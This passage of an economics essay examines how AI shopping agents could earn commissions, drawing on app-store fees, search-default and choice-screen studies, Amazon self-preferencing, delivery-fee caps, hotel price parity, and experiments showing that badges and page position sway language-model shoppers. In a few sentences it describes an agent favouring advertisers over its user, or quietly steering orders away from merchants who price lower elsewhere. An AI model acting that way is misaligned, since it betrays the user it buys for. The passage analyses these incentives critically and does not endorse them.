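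Only a small part of an app store's commission pays for handling money. Under the rates in Apple's *Payment options on the App Store in the EU*, in force since October 2026, a developer who uses another payment processor pays 20% instead of 26%. The six-point difference covers payment, currency conversion, tax and customer service. The remaining 20 points are the price of selling to people through the App Store. If a user taps a link in the app and buys on the developer's own website within seven days, Apple still charges 15%.

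Google Play similarly separates its service fee, which applies regardless of who takes the payment, from a fee for using its payment system. According to the Android Developers Blog (2026), the service fee is 10% on a developer's first $1 million a year and on subscriptions. Techzine reports that it is 20% on other purchases by new users, or 15% for developers in special programmes, and that the payment fee is 5%.

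These stores sell digital goods, which cost almost nothing to supply. A merchant that makes $20 on a $200 grinder couldn't pay a 20% fee. Even for digital goods, rates are falling. In March 2026 Apple cut its longtime standard rate of 30% to 25% in China, PPC Land reports. Lawsuits and regulators have pushed fees down elsewhere.

Apple also collects commissions on sales it can't see. Developers who take payments themselves must report every sale monthly, and Apple can audit them and remove the apps of those who don't pay. An agent operator that sends buyers to the merchant's own checkout can't see the sales either, and it could similarly threaten to stop recommending merchants that underreport.

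### Why Google stopped charging commission

Google had its own checkout and a huge audience, but in July 2020 it announced that it would stop charging retailers a commission when people bought their products without leaving Google. Bill Ready, its president of commerce, announced the change in *Buy on Google is now open and commission-free* (2020). The commission had been 5% to 15%, according to the answer on Marginal Revolution. Google also let sellers take payment through PayPal or Shopify, and it had made listings in its shopping results free earlier that year. Ready said in Think with Google's *The Update* that Google was "not trying to be the retailer" and that the free listings had raised clicks on its shopping pages by more than 70%.

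A firm that sells advertising has a good reason to make this choice, because merchants pay for advertisements and commissions out of the same profit. Suppose a merchant earns $20 on each $200 grinder, and five in every 100 people who click its advertisement buy one. A click is then worth $1 to the merchant. If a quicker checkout raises the number of buyers to six, a click is worth $1.20, and merchants competing for the advertising space may bid up to that amount. If Google also takes a 4% commission, the merchant's profit falls to $12 a sale and a click is worth only $0.72. Google then collects $0.48 in commission per click and up to $0.72 for the advertisement, the same $1.20 in total.

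A commission adds income if merchants bid less than a click is worth. If they bid half of that value, Google earns $0.60 per click with a free checkout and $0.84 with the commission. But some merchants would refuse the commission and stay out of the checkout. Only five in 100 people would then buy from them, and Google would earn $0.50 per click on their ads. The free checkout earns more if over 70% of merchants refuse, which is plausible when merchants have to opt in, as they did with OpenAI's 4% fee.

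Google has made the same choice for AI agents. Its new checkout lets people buy from a merchant inside AI Mode, Google's conversational search, or in its Gemini assistant. The merchant remains the seller of record, buyers pay through Google Pay, and Google's guide for merchants lists no commission. Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs both advertising and commerce at Google, announced these tools in *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed* (2026). Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that Google was adding new types of advertisement to AI Mode along with the checkout. Google's *How we're helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* says the company is also putting the checkout into shopping advertisements on YouTube.

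Google's choice suggests that a firm with many users and a large advertising business may earn more by letting merchants sell for free and charging them for ads. But few people used Google's checkout, so giving up the commission would have cost it little, and in 2020 it needed to attract sellers who could already sell on Amazon. Google also didn't have to pay for an AI agent to find and order each product.

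### What the operator keeps from one purchase

An operator's profit on a purchase by its agent is:

profit = fee rate × order value − lost advertising − computing − payment − refunds − fraud and mistakes

The merchant pays the fee but may pass some of it on to shoppers through higher prices. Forrester put the combined cost of OpenAI's fee and card processing at 7% or more per sale. It advised merchants to build that into their prices or to keep products with a small markup out of chatbots. The contract determines which charges the percentage fee applies to. Amazon's referral fee applies to the total price, including shipping and gift wrapping, so a 15% fee on a $40 product with $10 shipping is $7.50, not $6.

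Lost advertising is the income the operator would have earned from advertisers if the user had shopped without the agent. It equals the share of purchases that would have earned advertising income, multiplied by the income from each. The operator loses income only from its own advertising. If a ChatGPT agent buys something that the user would have found through a Google advertisement, Google loses the income, not OpenAI.

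The operator also pays for computing. Few figures on this are published, and Meta's are relative, not absolute amounts. Zuckerberg told analysts that Muse uses a lot of computing for now but that he expects its efficiency to improve more than tenfold within a year, according to a Chinese translation of the call in Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026).

More than a quarter of Muse's users have used it for shopping, so the shoppers' fees have to help pay for everyone else. Suppose each user costs Meta $3 a month in computing and one in four makes a $200 purchase each month. Each buyer then has to cover $12, but a 4% fee brings in only $8. If computing costs fell tenfold, each buyer would have to cover only $1.20.

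A forecast for Instant Checkout gives another estimate of how much computing a fee can pay for. Marketplace Pulse assumed that 2% of ChatGPT's 3.9 billion product queries a year would lead to a $70 order. OpenAI's 4% fee would then have brought in about $218 million a year, or less than six cents per query. If commission were its only revenue, an agent that used more than six cents of computing on the average query would lose money, and one that reads many web pages before answering could easily use more.

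If the merchant is the merchant of record, it pays the $6.10 for card processing. An operator that took the payment itself would have to cover that out of its $8 fee, which helps explain why OpenAI and Google leave the sale with the merchant.

Refunds also fall mostly on merchants. Businesses that sell through ChatGPT Wallet keep control of delivery, returns and customer service, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). The operator may have to return only its fee. Losses from fraud and mistakes are harder to assign, because banks and merchants have not settled who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. An operator that wants users to trust its agent may reimburse them anyway. Reimbursing one $200 order in 400 would cost it an average of $0.50 per order.

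The table shows the result for a $200 order. It assumes that half of the purchases would otherwise have earned the operator advertising income worth 5% of the price, that computing costs $1 per purchase, including the cost of unsuccessful searches, and that buyers return one order in ten. The merchant pays for card processing.

| | 1% fee | 4% fee | 10% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | $2.00 | $8.00 | $20.00 |
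| Computing | −$1.00 | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |
| Fees returned with refunds | −$0.20 | −$0.80 | −$2.00 |
| Fraud and mistakes | −$0.50 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Profit without an advertising business | $0.30 | $5.70 | $16.50 |
| Lost advertising | −$5.00 | −$5.00 | −$5.00 |
| Profit with an advertising business | −$4.70 | $0.70 | $11.50 |

At a 4% fee, lost advertising costs the operator more than twice as much as all its other costs combined. An operator without an advertising business can therefore make money at a rate that would cause heavy losses for an operator with one.

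### A year of fees from ten million users

If ten million users, about as many as Muse had in October, each spent $200 a month through an agent, their purchases would total $24 billion a year. A 4% fee would bring in $960 million a year, or $96 per user. The table shows this income at three fee rates, before the cost of running the agent. It also shows the income if half of the purchases replace sales that earned the operator 5% in advertising.

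| | 1% fee | 4% fee | 10% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $240 million | $960 million | $2.4 billion |
| Income per user | $24 | $96 | $240 |
| Yearly purchases needed to earn $300 per user | $30,000 | $7,500 | $3,000 |
| Income per user after lost advertising | −$36 | $36 | $180 |
| Purchases needed to earn $300 after lost advertising | No amount is enough | $20,000 | $4,000 |

Zuckerberg's forecast for Muse implies an annual income of at least $300 per user. To bring in $300 at a 4% fee, each user would have to spend $7,500 a year through it, or about 33 orders of the average size Forter recorded. If ten million people did that, they would spend $75 billion a year, a quarter of independent sellers' estimated $300 billion in sales on Amazon's US site.

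Current sales are far smaller. If Muse placed about 11,500 orders every day of the year, the rough estimate for Black Friday, a 4% fee would bring in about $38 million, a twenty-fifth of the $960 million. Most days have fewer orders than Black Friday. Eastmoney's summary of the earnings call suggests that Meta's AI products may start to add revenue in 2027, but that large-scale revenue will take longer.

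Even $960 million is only what Meta's advertising brings in in about a day and a half. For fees of $96 a year per user to add a tenth to Meta's advertising income, Muse would need over 260 million users who each spend $200 a month. That would be hard to achieve, but Muse's income may not have to come from shopping alone. Meta also plans to sell subscriptions to heavy users and businesses, and people can connect Muse to Meta's other apps to make their advertisements more relevant. If more relevant advertisements added 10% to the advertising income from a user worth $300 a year, they would bring in $30, almost as much as the $36 that a 4% fee leaves after lost advertising.

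A higher rate solves the problem in theory, but a merchant that makes a 20% profit can afford a 10% fee only if at least half of the agent's orders are sales it would not otherwise have made.

The results also depend heavily on what advertising is worth. Merchants that sell their own brands on Amazon often spend more than 10% of their sales on advertising there. If half of an agent's purchases replaced such sales, the lost advertising income would be at least 5% of everything the agent bought, and a 4% fee would not cover it. To be profitable, the fee rate has to exceed the advertising rate multiplied by the share of the agent's purchases that would otherwise have earned advertising income.

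### Which kinds of firm are best placed

The same fee is worth more to some firms than others, mainly because an agent threatens different amounts of their existing income.

| Type of firm | How it could earn from an agent | Existing income at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace, such as Amazon | Referral fees and advertising on its own site | Nearly all of its income from an order that goes elsewhere |
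| Search firm, such as Google | Advertisements next to the agent's suggestions | Advertisements on the results pages the agent replaces |
| Social network, such as Meta | Commissions, subscriptions, better-targeted advertisements | Some advertising, if merchants lower their bids |
| Model developer funded by subscriptions, such as OpenAI | Subscriptions, and perhaps commissions later | Very little |
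| Payment company, such as Visa or Stripe | Its usual charge on each payment | Very little |

Marketplaces have the most to lose from outside agents. Amazon might earn $30 in referral fees and $20 in advertising on a $200 grinder. If an outside agent bought the grinder on Amazon, Amazon would keep only the $30. If the agent bought it from the merchant's own site, Amazon would get nothing. A 4% commission on a $200 order from another shop would bring in $8, so Amazon would need more than six of those orders to replace one of its own. Amazon's own agent is therefore more useful for keeping shoppers than for earning commissions elsewhere.

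Amazon's high fees also give sellers a reason to look for alternatives. Marketplace Pulse's *The Paradoxical Dependence of Amazon & Its Sellers* reports that the number of active sellers on its US site fell from 584,000 in January 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026, partly because of rising fees. Amazon's advertising income grew by 10.9% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Digital Commerce 360, compared with about 24% a year earlier. Agents placed too few orders in that period to explain the slowdown.

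A search firm's best advertising space is the results page for a search like "coffee grinder". An agent that searches and buys by itself never shows the user that page. Google can protect its income by putting ads in AI Mode and letting people buy from them, but then users still have to look at the options and choose.

A social network is in a better position, because people see its advertisements while scrolling, not while shopping. Someone who asks Muse to buy a grinder will still look at Instagram that evening, so Meta can sell the same advertising space as before, but the price may fall. Suppose a user sees an advertisement for one brand's grinder and asks Muse to buy it, but Muse finds a better one from another brand and buys that instead. The first brand has paid for an advertisement that led to a competitor's sale, and it will bid less next time. Meta could avoid this by having Muse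 favour brands that advertise, which would help its advertising business but harm the user. Meta runs Facebook Marketplace, but it has no retail business on Amazon's scale, so it depends more than Amazon does on other companies giving its agent access.

OpenAI has little advertising income to lose, so it could profit from a lower commission than Google or Meta could. A $20 monthly subscription brings in as much as a 4% fee on $6,000 of purchases a year, and that income doesn't depend on merchants. But most users don't subscribe, and they still use computing power. By the time its 4% fee began, OpenAI had also announced that it would test advertising and promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. The more it earns from advertising, the more income it will have to lose, as Google does.

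A payment company runs no agent, so it has no computing bill, and it gets paid whichever agent shoppers use. On a $200 order through Instant Checkout, which required Shopify's own payment service, card processing brought in $6.10 and OpenAI's fee brought in $8. But banks and card networks took part of the $6.10, and most of these orders would probably have been paid by card anyway. Payment companies gain only when agents lead people to buy more or to pay by card instead of some other way. Their interest in agents is partly defensive, since an agent that could pay straight from a bank account would cut them out of the purchase.

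## Field studies of platform power over users and sellers

An agent operator can count on a year of fees only if people keep using the agent they start with and merchants can't avoid paying. Agents that buy things are too new to show whether either will happen. Similar disputes have arisen over search engines, browsers, marketplaces, delivery apps and hotel booking sites, and economists have studied what their users and sellers did. Some of these studies randomly assign people to different conditions, and many of the others are natural experiments, which compare places where a rule changed with places where it didn't.

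### Google users who tried Bing

Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches. People may prefer it, or they may use it because it came with their browser and they have never tried another search engine. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment to distinguish these explanations. In spring 2024 they recruited 2,354 Americans who searched on a desktop or laptop computer, and a browser extension recorded their searches for two months. The analysis covers the 1,461 who had usable records and kept the extension installed to the end. Before the experiment, 96% of participants used Google for most searches.

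| What the researchers did with Google users | What happened |
|---|---|
| Asked them to choose a default search engine | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Paid them $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 58% switched, and a third of those kept Bing |
| Paid them $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted, and 46% of those were on Bing two months later |

Asking people to choose a search engine made almost no difference, but having them try Bing did. Two-thirds of those who decided to keep it after two weeks said it was better than they had expected. In the group that the researchers left alone, 38% of those still on Bing said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered. A default therefore keeps some people through inattention, but it also prevents people from learning what the alternative is like.

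An agent that comes with a phone or a messaging app would have the same advantage until a rival got people to try something else, which might not cost much. If a rival offered 100 people $10 each and they responded like the Google users, 58 would accept and 19 would stay, so each user gained would cost about $30. A user who spends $200 a month through an agent with a 4% fee brings in $96 a year. But people may want more than $10 to give a new agent access to their card and email account.

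The researchers also reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants without telling them. These participants rated Bing as worse, but its share fell by only about three percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect, though the true loss could be as high as nine points. In the steering models, an operator gives good advice partly because users leave when it doesn't, but few of these participants left. A bad choice by an agent costs the user money, which might provoke a stronger reaction, but it is also harder to notice than a bad page of search results.

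Allcott and colleagues then built a model from the results and simulated how different remedies would affect Bing's 11% share of desktop searches in the United States.

| Simulated change | Bing's share | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Remove inattention, switching costs and wrong beliefs about quality | Rises to 24% | $6 a year better off on average |
| Ask Chrome users to choose when they install the browser | Rises by 1.3 points | Slightly better off |
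| Make Bing the default on every browser | Rises by 39 points | $73 a year worse off on average |
| Make Bing the default, then ask people to choose later | Rises by 15 points | Almost no change |

Even with every obstacle removed, Google would keep about three-quarters of the market, so most of its lead comes from people liking it. *Models V. Markets* goes further and argues that users' inertia explains the search market poorly. The experiment partly supports that argument, since it found that switching costs were negligible. But in the fitted model 34% of users never reconsider their search engine, which leaves a large group that a rival cannot reach.

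In the model, sharing Google's data with Bing would only raise the share of the studied searches in which Bing's users click on a result from 23.5% to 24.8%. This estimate rests on stronger assumptions than the others. It is also weak evidence about agents, because Bing would receive the pooled clicks of millions of people, while a new agent would benefit most from one person's own history, such as their shoe size, past orders and the brands they dislike.

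The experiment covered only computers, where changing the search engine takes a few clicks, and the participants were better educated and better paid than Americans in general. The Sloan Foundation and two universities paid for the work. Three of the five authors had worked at Microsoft Research, a fourth had consulted for Google in lawsuits, and Microsoft supplied Bing's search logs. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes a similar experiment that includes iPhones, where the researchers can change the default automatically. They had begun collecting data but had no results to report.

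### Choice screens in Europe

A choice screen asks people to pick a service instead of starting them on a preset one. European regulators made Microsoft show one for web browsers in 2010. According to Vasquez Duque's *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two* (2026), antitrust specialists assumed for more than ten years that it had worked, and regulators relied on that assumption when they reused the idea for Android phones in 2020.

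Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, measured how Google's market share changed after regulators intervened in its search defaults. It fell by less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area, but by more than ten points in Russia and Turkey. The interventions differed in how many users they reached and in other ways, and the local markets also differed. Vasquez Duque complains that people have misread the Android results as proof that choice screens can substantially cut a dominant firm's share.

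The EU's Digital Markets Act, a law on large platforms, brought browser choice screens to phones in March 2024. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared daily use of Mozilla's Firefox browser in the 27 EU countries with that in 43 other countries. Fifteen months or more after the rule began, Firefox use was 113% higher on Apple devices than it would otherwise have been, but only 12% higher on Android.

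Apple and Google had followed the same rule differently. Apple showed the browser choice screen to people who opened Safari, including on phones they already owned. Google showed it mainly to people setting up a new phone, and usually left Chrome in the row of icons at the bottom of the home screen whichever browser they chose. A later version of Apple's software replaced Safari with the chosen browser in the same row on iPhones.

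The effect on Apple devices also built slowly. It was 12% in the first month and 43% in the second, so a one-month study would have found about a tenth of the eventual gain.

These percentages are relative to a small base of about 870,000 average daily Firefox users on Apple devices across the EU, which has some 450 million people. Doubling that figure would barely change the market shares of Safari and Chrome, so the result is compatible with the small effects that Decarolis and colleagues found. Akesson and colleagues had data only on Firefox, so they can't tell which browsers lost users. Mozilla provided the data, employs two of the seven authors and funded an earlier project by four of the others.

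*Six Million Selections Later*, Mozilla's own account, reports that people have picked Firefox about six million times on these screens. Daily Firefox use across both kinds of phone rose by about 26% in the long run, or roughly a million users. Much of the difference between the two figures is probably people who picked Firefox once and rarely opened it, or who would have used it anyway.

Choice screens for AI agents would probably help a small rival that people already know, as they knew Firefox, more than a startup whose agent is unfamiliar to most people. The search experiment suggests that a screen shown during phone setup would do little, because people would not yet have tried any agent. Google's rivals in maps have fared worse than Firefox. According to Akesson and colleagues, Pape and Rossi (2026) found little evidence that rival map services gained traffic after the Digital Markets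 Act led Google to change its map results.

### Whether people settle on one AI assistant

No field experiment seems to have changed which AI assistant people start with, so the evidence comes from surveys, interviews and usage records. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 and weighted the answers to represent American adults who use AI. Zou works at Profound, which helps brands track how they appear in AI answers.

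| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Main users per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% | 68 |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% | 33 |
| Claude | 34% | 7% | 21 |
| Copilot | 35% | 4% | 12 |
| Grok | 20% | 2% | 9 |
| Meta AI | 21% | 0.6% | 3 |

Meta and Microsoft had put their assistants in products that already had huge audiences, including WhatsApp and Windows. In Zou's survey, one in five users had tried Meta AI in the past month, but fewer than one in a hundred relied on it. With an existing audience, it is evidently much easier to get people to try an assistant than to get them to depend on it. The survey predates Muse, which does things Meta AI didn't, so it can't show whether Muse will keep its users any better.

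Google's case looks more like an effect of default placement. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that 73% of Android owners who use dedicated AI services use Gemini, against 49% of iPhone owners. PYMNTS attributes most of the gap to default placement. But people who like Google's services may be more likely to buy an Android phone, so the default could explain only part of the gap.

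*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* tracked seven assistants through app-store data from May 2023 to December 2025. When one company launched a major product, the whole category tended to grow, with little sign that the leading assistants took users from each other. Firms can grow without taking users from rivals while many people are still choosing their first assistant. Once most people have one, firms will have to win users from rivals to keep growing, and the strength of defaults will matter more.

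Many people use more than one assistant. In Zou's survey, four in five had tried a second one, and 43% used different assistants for different tasks. Firullo's *Beyond Search* (2026) found a similar share using browsing records, which don't depend on people's memory. About half of that panel used AI chatbots, and about 40% of those people used several. The 170 active users in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) averaged 2.8 assistants each, but they were unusually keen on technology.

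These figures may give merchants too much hope of lower fees. Fees fall only when people ask two agents about the same purchase, and someone who writes code with Claude and plans meals with ChatGPT may still use only one of them for every purchase. Zou's survey can't show how often people ask two agents about a purchase, because its six categories of task didn't include shopping. It does happen with other questions. One person interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) pasted ChatGPT's answers into Gemini to look for supporting evidence, then went back to ChatGPT.

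People also underrate assistants they haven't used, much as Google users underrated Bing. Zou found that 41% of people who knew of Claude but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. This is weaker evidence than the search experiment, because people who disliked Claude would have stopped using it and wouldn't be counted among its users.

Leaving an agent could be harder than leaving a search engine. An agent can switch shops without any effort from its user, but a user who switches agents would have to store a card again, reconnect accounts and teach the new agent their tastes. Another participant in *One Is Not Enough* stayed with Gemini for hobbies because its memory already included their passion for birds, and said retraining Claude would take a whole day. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues, much as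 Kapoor and colleagues do, that this kind of memory will concentrate the market, but offers no data. Zou's survey points to habit more than lock-in. People whose main assistant was Gemini were the least likely to use several assistants, but they also reported the least difficulty in switching.

The assistant people use affects which shops they hear about. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, sent real shoppers' questions to several AI services. On average, ChatGPT and Gemini shared only 5.4% of the websites they cited for the same question, and in 77% of comparisons they shared none. A merchant that ChatGPT recommends may not appear when someone asks Gemini, which makes it riskier for merchants to refuse either service's terms.

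### Amazon's ranking of its own products

Self-preferencing is hard to prove because a platform's own product may rank highly for good reasons. Amazon's own batteries might arrive sooner or be returned less often than the brands listed below them, and outsiders can't see all of these differences. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, had participants install a browser extension that recorded what Amazon showed them. Amazon's brands ranked above products that were similar in every way the researchers could observe. The extra prominence was 30% to 60% of what sponsored products get, so Amazon was giving its own brands some of the prominence that other sellers have to buy.

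Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, studied how Amazon's own products ranked in more than 8 million search results from 22 of its national sites. They ranked 24 places higher on average than other products with similar basic characteristics. The EU named Amazon a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act in September 2023, and soon afterwards the advantage shrank from 30 places to 20. The rankings of other major brands did not change.

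A sudden drop is better evidence than a high ranking, because the quality of Amazon's products is unlikely to have fallen that autumn. The cause of the drop is less certain, because it also appeared on Amazon's sites outside Europe, where the law doesn't apply. Amazon may have changed its ranking everywhere in response to the law. But Waldfogel notes that the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon over the same practice that month, so the law, the lawsuit or both could have prompted the change.

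Amazon's shoppers seem unlikely to punish it for the way it ranks products. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) hid Amazon's own brands from some shoppers between June and October 2023 and compared them with others who saw the normal site. The first group bought similar products from other brands. They didn't search longer, and they were no more likely to shop elsewhere. An agent operator could probably leave a merchant off the shortlist just as easily if it had a close substitute to offer.

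*An engine not a camera* (2024) directly measures performative power, which is how far a platform can change what its users do by changing its algorithm. The study used a browser extension to rearrange people's Google results and recorded how their clicks changed. The effect is partial on a search page because people can scroll down, but it is close to total when an agent buys its own first choice, unless the user rejects the purchase.

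An agent could weaken the power Amazon gets from ranking products while giving similar power to the agent's operator. Software can read fifty search results as easily as five, so a product in 24th place is not much worse off than one in first place. But the agent's choices are harder to audit. A browser extension can record where every product appears on Amazon, whereas an agent may name only one product, and may choose different products for two people because it has stored different information about them.

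Amazon also competes with the sellers on its platform, which Meta mostly doesn't do because it sells few products of its own. Amazon's sponsored listings are a closer comparison for Muse, because Meta would favour whichever merchants pay it.

### Caps on delivery commissions

Food delivery apps closely resemble a shopping agent that charges commission. They bring restaurants some new orders and some that the restaurants would have received anyway, and charge up to 30% per order, according to Public Health Post's *Greedflation*. Several US cities have capped these commissions to help independent restaurants.

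In *Regulating Powerful Platforms*, Li and Wang (2024) followed 14 US locations over 20 weeks to study caps meant to help independent restaurants by limiting the fees that delivery apps charge them. Orders and revenue fell at the independents and rose at the chains, which still paid the original fees. After the caps, the apps became less likely to recommend independents and promoted chains instead. Platform Papers' summary of the study adds that independents' net profit also fell, so the lower fees didn't make up for the lost orders.

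The apps' reaction fits the steering models. Suppose an app charges independents 30% and chains 25%, and a city then caps the independents' rate at 15%. On a $30 order before the cap, the app earned $9 from an independent and $7.50 from a chain, so it had a small reason to prefer the independent. After the cap, it earns $4.50 from the independent, so recommending the chain brings in $3 more.

Li and Wang also found that the apps raised delivery fees for consumers in cities with caps. The two-sided market models predict this, because a customer is worth less to the app once restaurants pay less for each order.

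*Price Controls in a Multi-Sided Market* covers all the major US delivery platforms in 14 metropolitan areas. It compares places with and without caps and models how everyone responds. It finds that restaurants gain from the caps overall, but consumers lose because fees go up, even though more restaurants join the apps and some cut their menu prices. The losses are larger than the gains. Li and Wang instead found harm to independent restaurants, possibly because they tracked them separately over a few months. Both studies found that consumers paid more for delivery.

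*Price Controls in a Multi-Sided Market* also found that restaurants are in the same position as the two grinder shops. Restaurants together earn less than they would if the apps didn't exist, while diners gain.

If a regulator capped agents' commissions, operators would probably try to recover the lost revenue elsewhere, though perhaps not from users. Delivery apps could add a dollar to the fee customers already paid on each order, but Muse is free to most people, and starting to charge could drive many of them away. Meta would find it easier to sell placement on the shortlist or send orders to merchants outside the cap. A cap that covered all merchants and included placement fees would leave less room for this.

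Like Muse now, delivery apps also took orders for businesses that had signed no contract. Grubhub listed restaurants without their agreement and charged them no commission. The restaurants' takeaway revenue rose, especially at independents, but the gains disappeared when a policy change in California led to their removal from Grubhub. Merchants that block agents could therefore be giving up sales, at least while the agents charge them nothing.

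### App prices after Apple cut its commission

Buyers benefit from a lower platform fee only if sellers lower their prices. Choi (2025), in *What Happens to App Prices when Developers Pay Lower Commission Fees?*, tested whether they do, using Apple's sales records. In March 2024, Apple offered developers in the EU new terms that typically cut its commission by about ten percentage points. For some 21,000 apps and in-app purchases, Choi compared prices in the three months before each developer accepted the terms with prices in the three months after. Developers kept or raised the price of 91% of these products, and saved €20.1 million in commission.

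Even the few price cuts may have had little to do with the commission. Among developers who accepted the terms in September 2024, 7% of prices fell, compared with 4% over the same months a year earlier, when the commission had not changed. The median price cut in the whole study was 2.5%.

Choi works at Analysis Group, a consulting firm, and Apple paid for the study. Apple can use the result to argue that forcing its commission down doesn't help consumers. The study had no comparison group of similar developers who kept the old terms. It also covered a short period, although extending the period to eight months for some developers gave almost the same result.

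The finding is still plausible because it fits Guo and colleagues' model, in which commissions don't affect the price of goods that cost nothing to supply. If its commission fell, a shop that sells physical goods would have a reason to lower its price, and competition with other shops would give it another. Choi's results are therefore a poor guide to how a cut in Meta's fee would affect the price of a coffee grinder.

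Small changes in commission might still not reach buyers. If an agent's commission fell from 4% to 2%, a shop that sells a grinder for $199 on every channel would save about $4 per sale and might not bother to change the price.

### Hotels that may charge less elsewhere

A merchant could respond to an agent's fee by charging less to people who buy from it directly. Hotel booking sites long tried to prevent this with price-parity clauses, which forbid a hotel from offering a lower price elsewhere. These clauses help produce the uniform prices that Edelman and Wright analysed.

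In 2015, France became the first country to ban all parity clauses. *The Price Effects of Prohibiting Price Parity Clauses* (Ma, Mantovani and colleagues, 2026) compares French hotels with those in countries that still allowed some clauses, using monthly records from 166 hotels in seven European countries. The hotels belonged to three global chains, which provided figures that outsiders rarely see. Three of the five authors worked for EU bodies.

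| How guests booked | Share of room nights | What happened to French prices |
|---|---|---|
| Booking sites | 18% | No significant change |
| Hotels' own websites | 17% | No significant change |
| By phone, by email or in person | 46% | Fell by 5.3%, about €8.50 per booking |

The hotels had won the right to undercut the booking sites online but mostly didn't use it. Ma and colleagues think they feared retaliation. Booking sites have pushed hotels down the rankings for offering lower prices elsewhere and reserved the best places for hotels that keep prices equal. The sites could easily check a hotel's website, but not what a receptionist said on the phone. The share of bookings made through the sites fell by 2.1% relative to the other countries, and the share made directly offline rose by 4.6%.

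Guests who booked offline may have saved up to €217 million over the period, which is small compared with the French hotel industry's yearly revenue of about €25 billion. The ban may also have helped lower commissions. At the one chain that supplied its rates, the average commission paid to booking sites fell everywhere, but it fell further in France.

Other studies found more price movement online. *Price Parity Clauses for Hotel Room Booking* (Ennis, Ivaldi and Lagos, 2020) found that rooms became relatively cheaper on hotels' direct channels after EU authorities narrowed the clauses, particularly at mid-level and luxury hotels. Ma and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Mantovani and others that compared Booking.com prices in Corsica, where the French ban applied, with those in neighbouring Sardinia. Prices in Corsica fell at first, but the difference had mostly faded by the second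 year. None of these results suggests that the ban had a strong effect on its own, and the risk of losing a good place in the rankings seems to have kept many prices the same across booking channels.

An agent operator could enforce equal prices more easily than a booking site could. Its agent already visits merchants' websites to shop, so it would see a lower direct price immediately and could send the next order to another shop without explanation. Merchants could hide their discounts as the French hotels did, for example in emails to past customers, but the operator could see those emails too if the user has connected an email account to the agent.

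Travellers could save €8.50 on a hotel room by phoning the hotel, but many never thought of doing so. An agent that works only for its user could email the hotel to ask for the lower rate every time, and more hotels might then offer one.

Equal prices also protect established platforms from cheaper rivals. According to *Price parity agreements* (2026), parity clauses make it harder for a new platform to gain its first customers by charging sellers less. Suppose Muse charged merchants 4% and OpenAI's Wallet still charged nothing. A merchant would save $8 on a $200 grinder ordered through ChatGPT and could take $5 off for ChatGPT users, which would give Muse's users a reason to switch. If Meta required the merchant to charge everyone the same price, the merchant would keep the $8, and shoppers would never find out that one agent charged merchants less than the other.

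## Experiments with AI agents as shoppers

Marketplaces and booking sites earn money partly from the order in which they show things to people. When an AI agent does the shopping, software reads the list instead, and researchers have begun to test what influences its choices. In most of these experiments, researchers build a mock shop or market, randomly change a product's price, position, rating or badge, and tell a language model to buy something. They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. Because they assign badges at random, if the model buys products with badges more often, the badge is the reason. The experiments use the same kinds of model that operators use to build real shopping agents, but the shops and customers are invented.

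### Position, price and badges

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. The agent gets a screenshot of the page and is told to pick whatever would suit a typical person. The researchers used real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and made 500 versions of the page for each category. In every version they shuffled the products, slightly altered prices, ratings and review counts, and added labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, made a total of 11,640 usable choices.

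The researchers then estimated how many points each feature adds to a product's score, where

chance of choosing a product = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all eight products

The table shows how the chance of being picked changes for a product that the agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time. With GPT-4.1, for example, a "Sponsored" label lowers the product's score by 0.248 points, which cuts that chance to 8%. The price row is calculated from the same estimates.

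| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price up by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Rating up by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

Like careful shoppers, the agents favoured products with low prices, good ratings and many reviews. They were less likely to choose advertised products, by about as much as if the price had risen 9% to 17%. The shop's own endorsement had a much larger effect in a product's favour. With Gemini, a seller with the "Overall Pick" badge could charge 138% more and sell as often as without it. A platform that awards such badges could use them to favour its own brands.

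A product's position strongly affected the agents' choices, and the effect differed by model. The estimates imply that if all eight products were identical, 100 agents would choose as follows.

| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11 | 37 | 13 |
| Top row, second | 27 | 12 | 8 |
| Top row, third | 23 | 12 | 20 |
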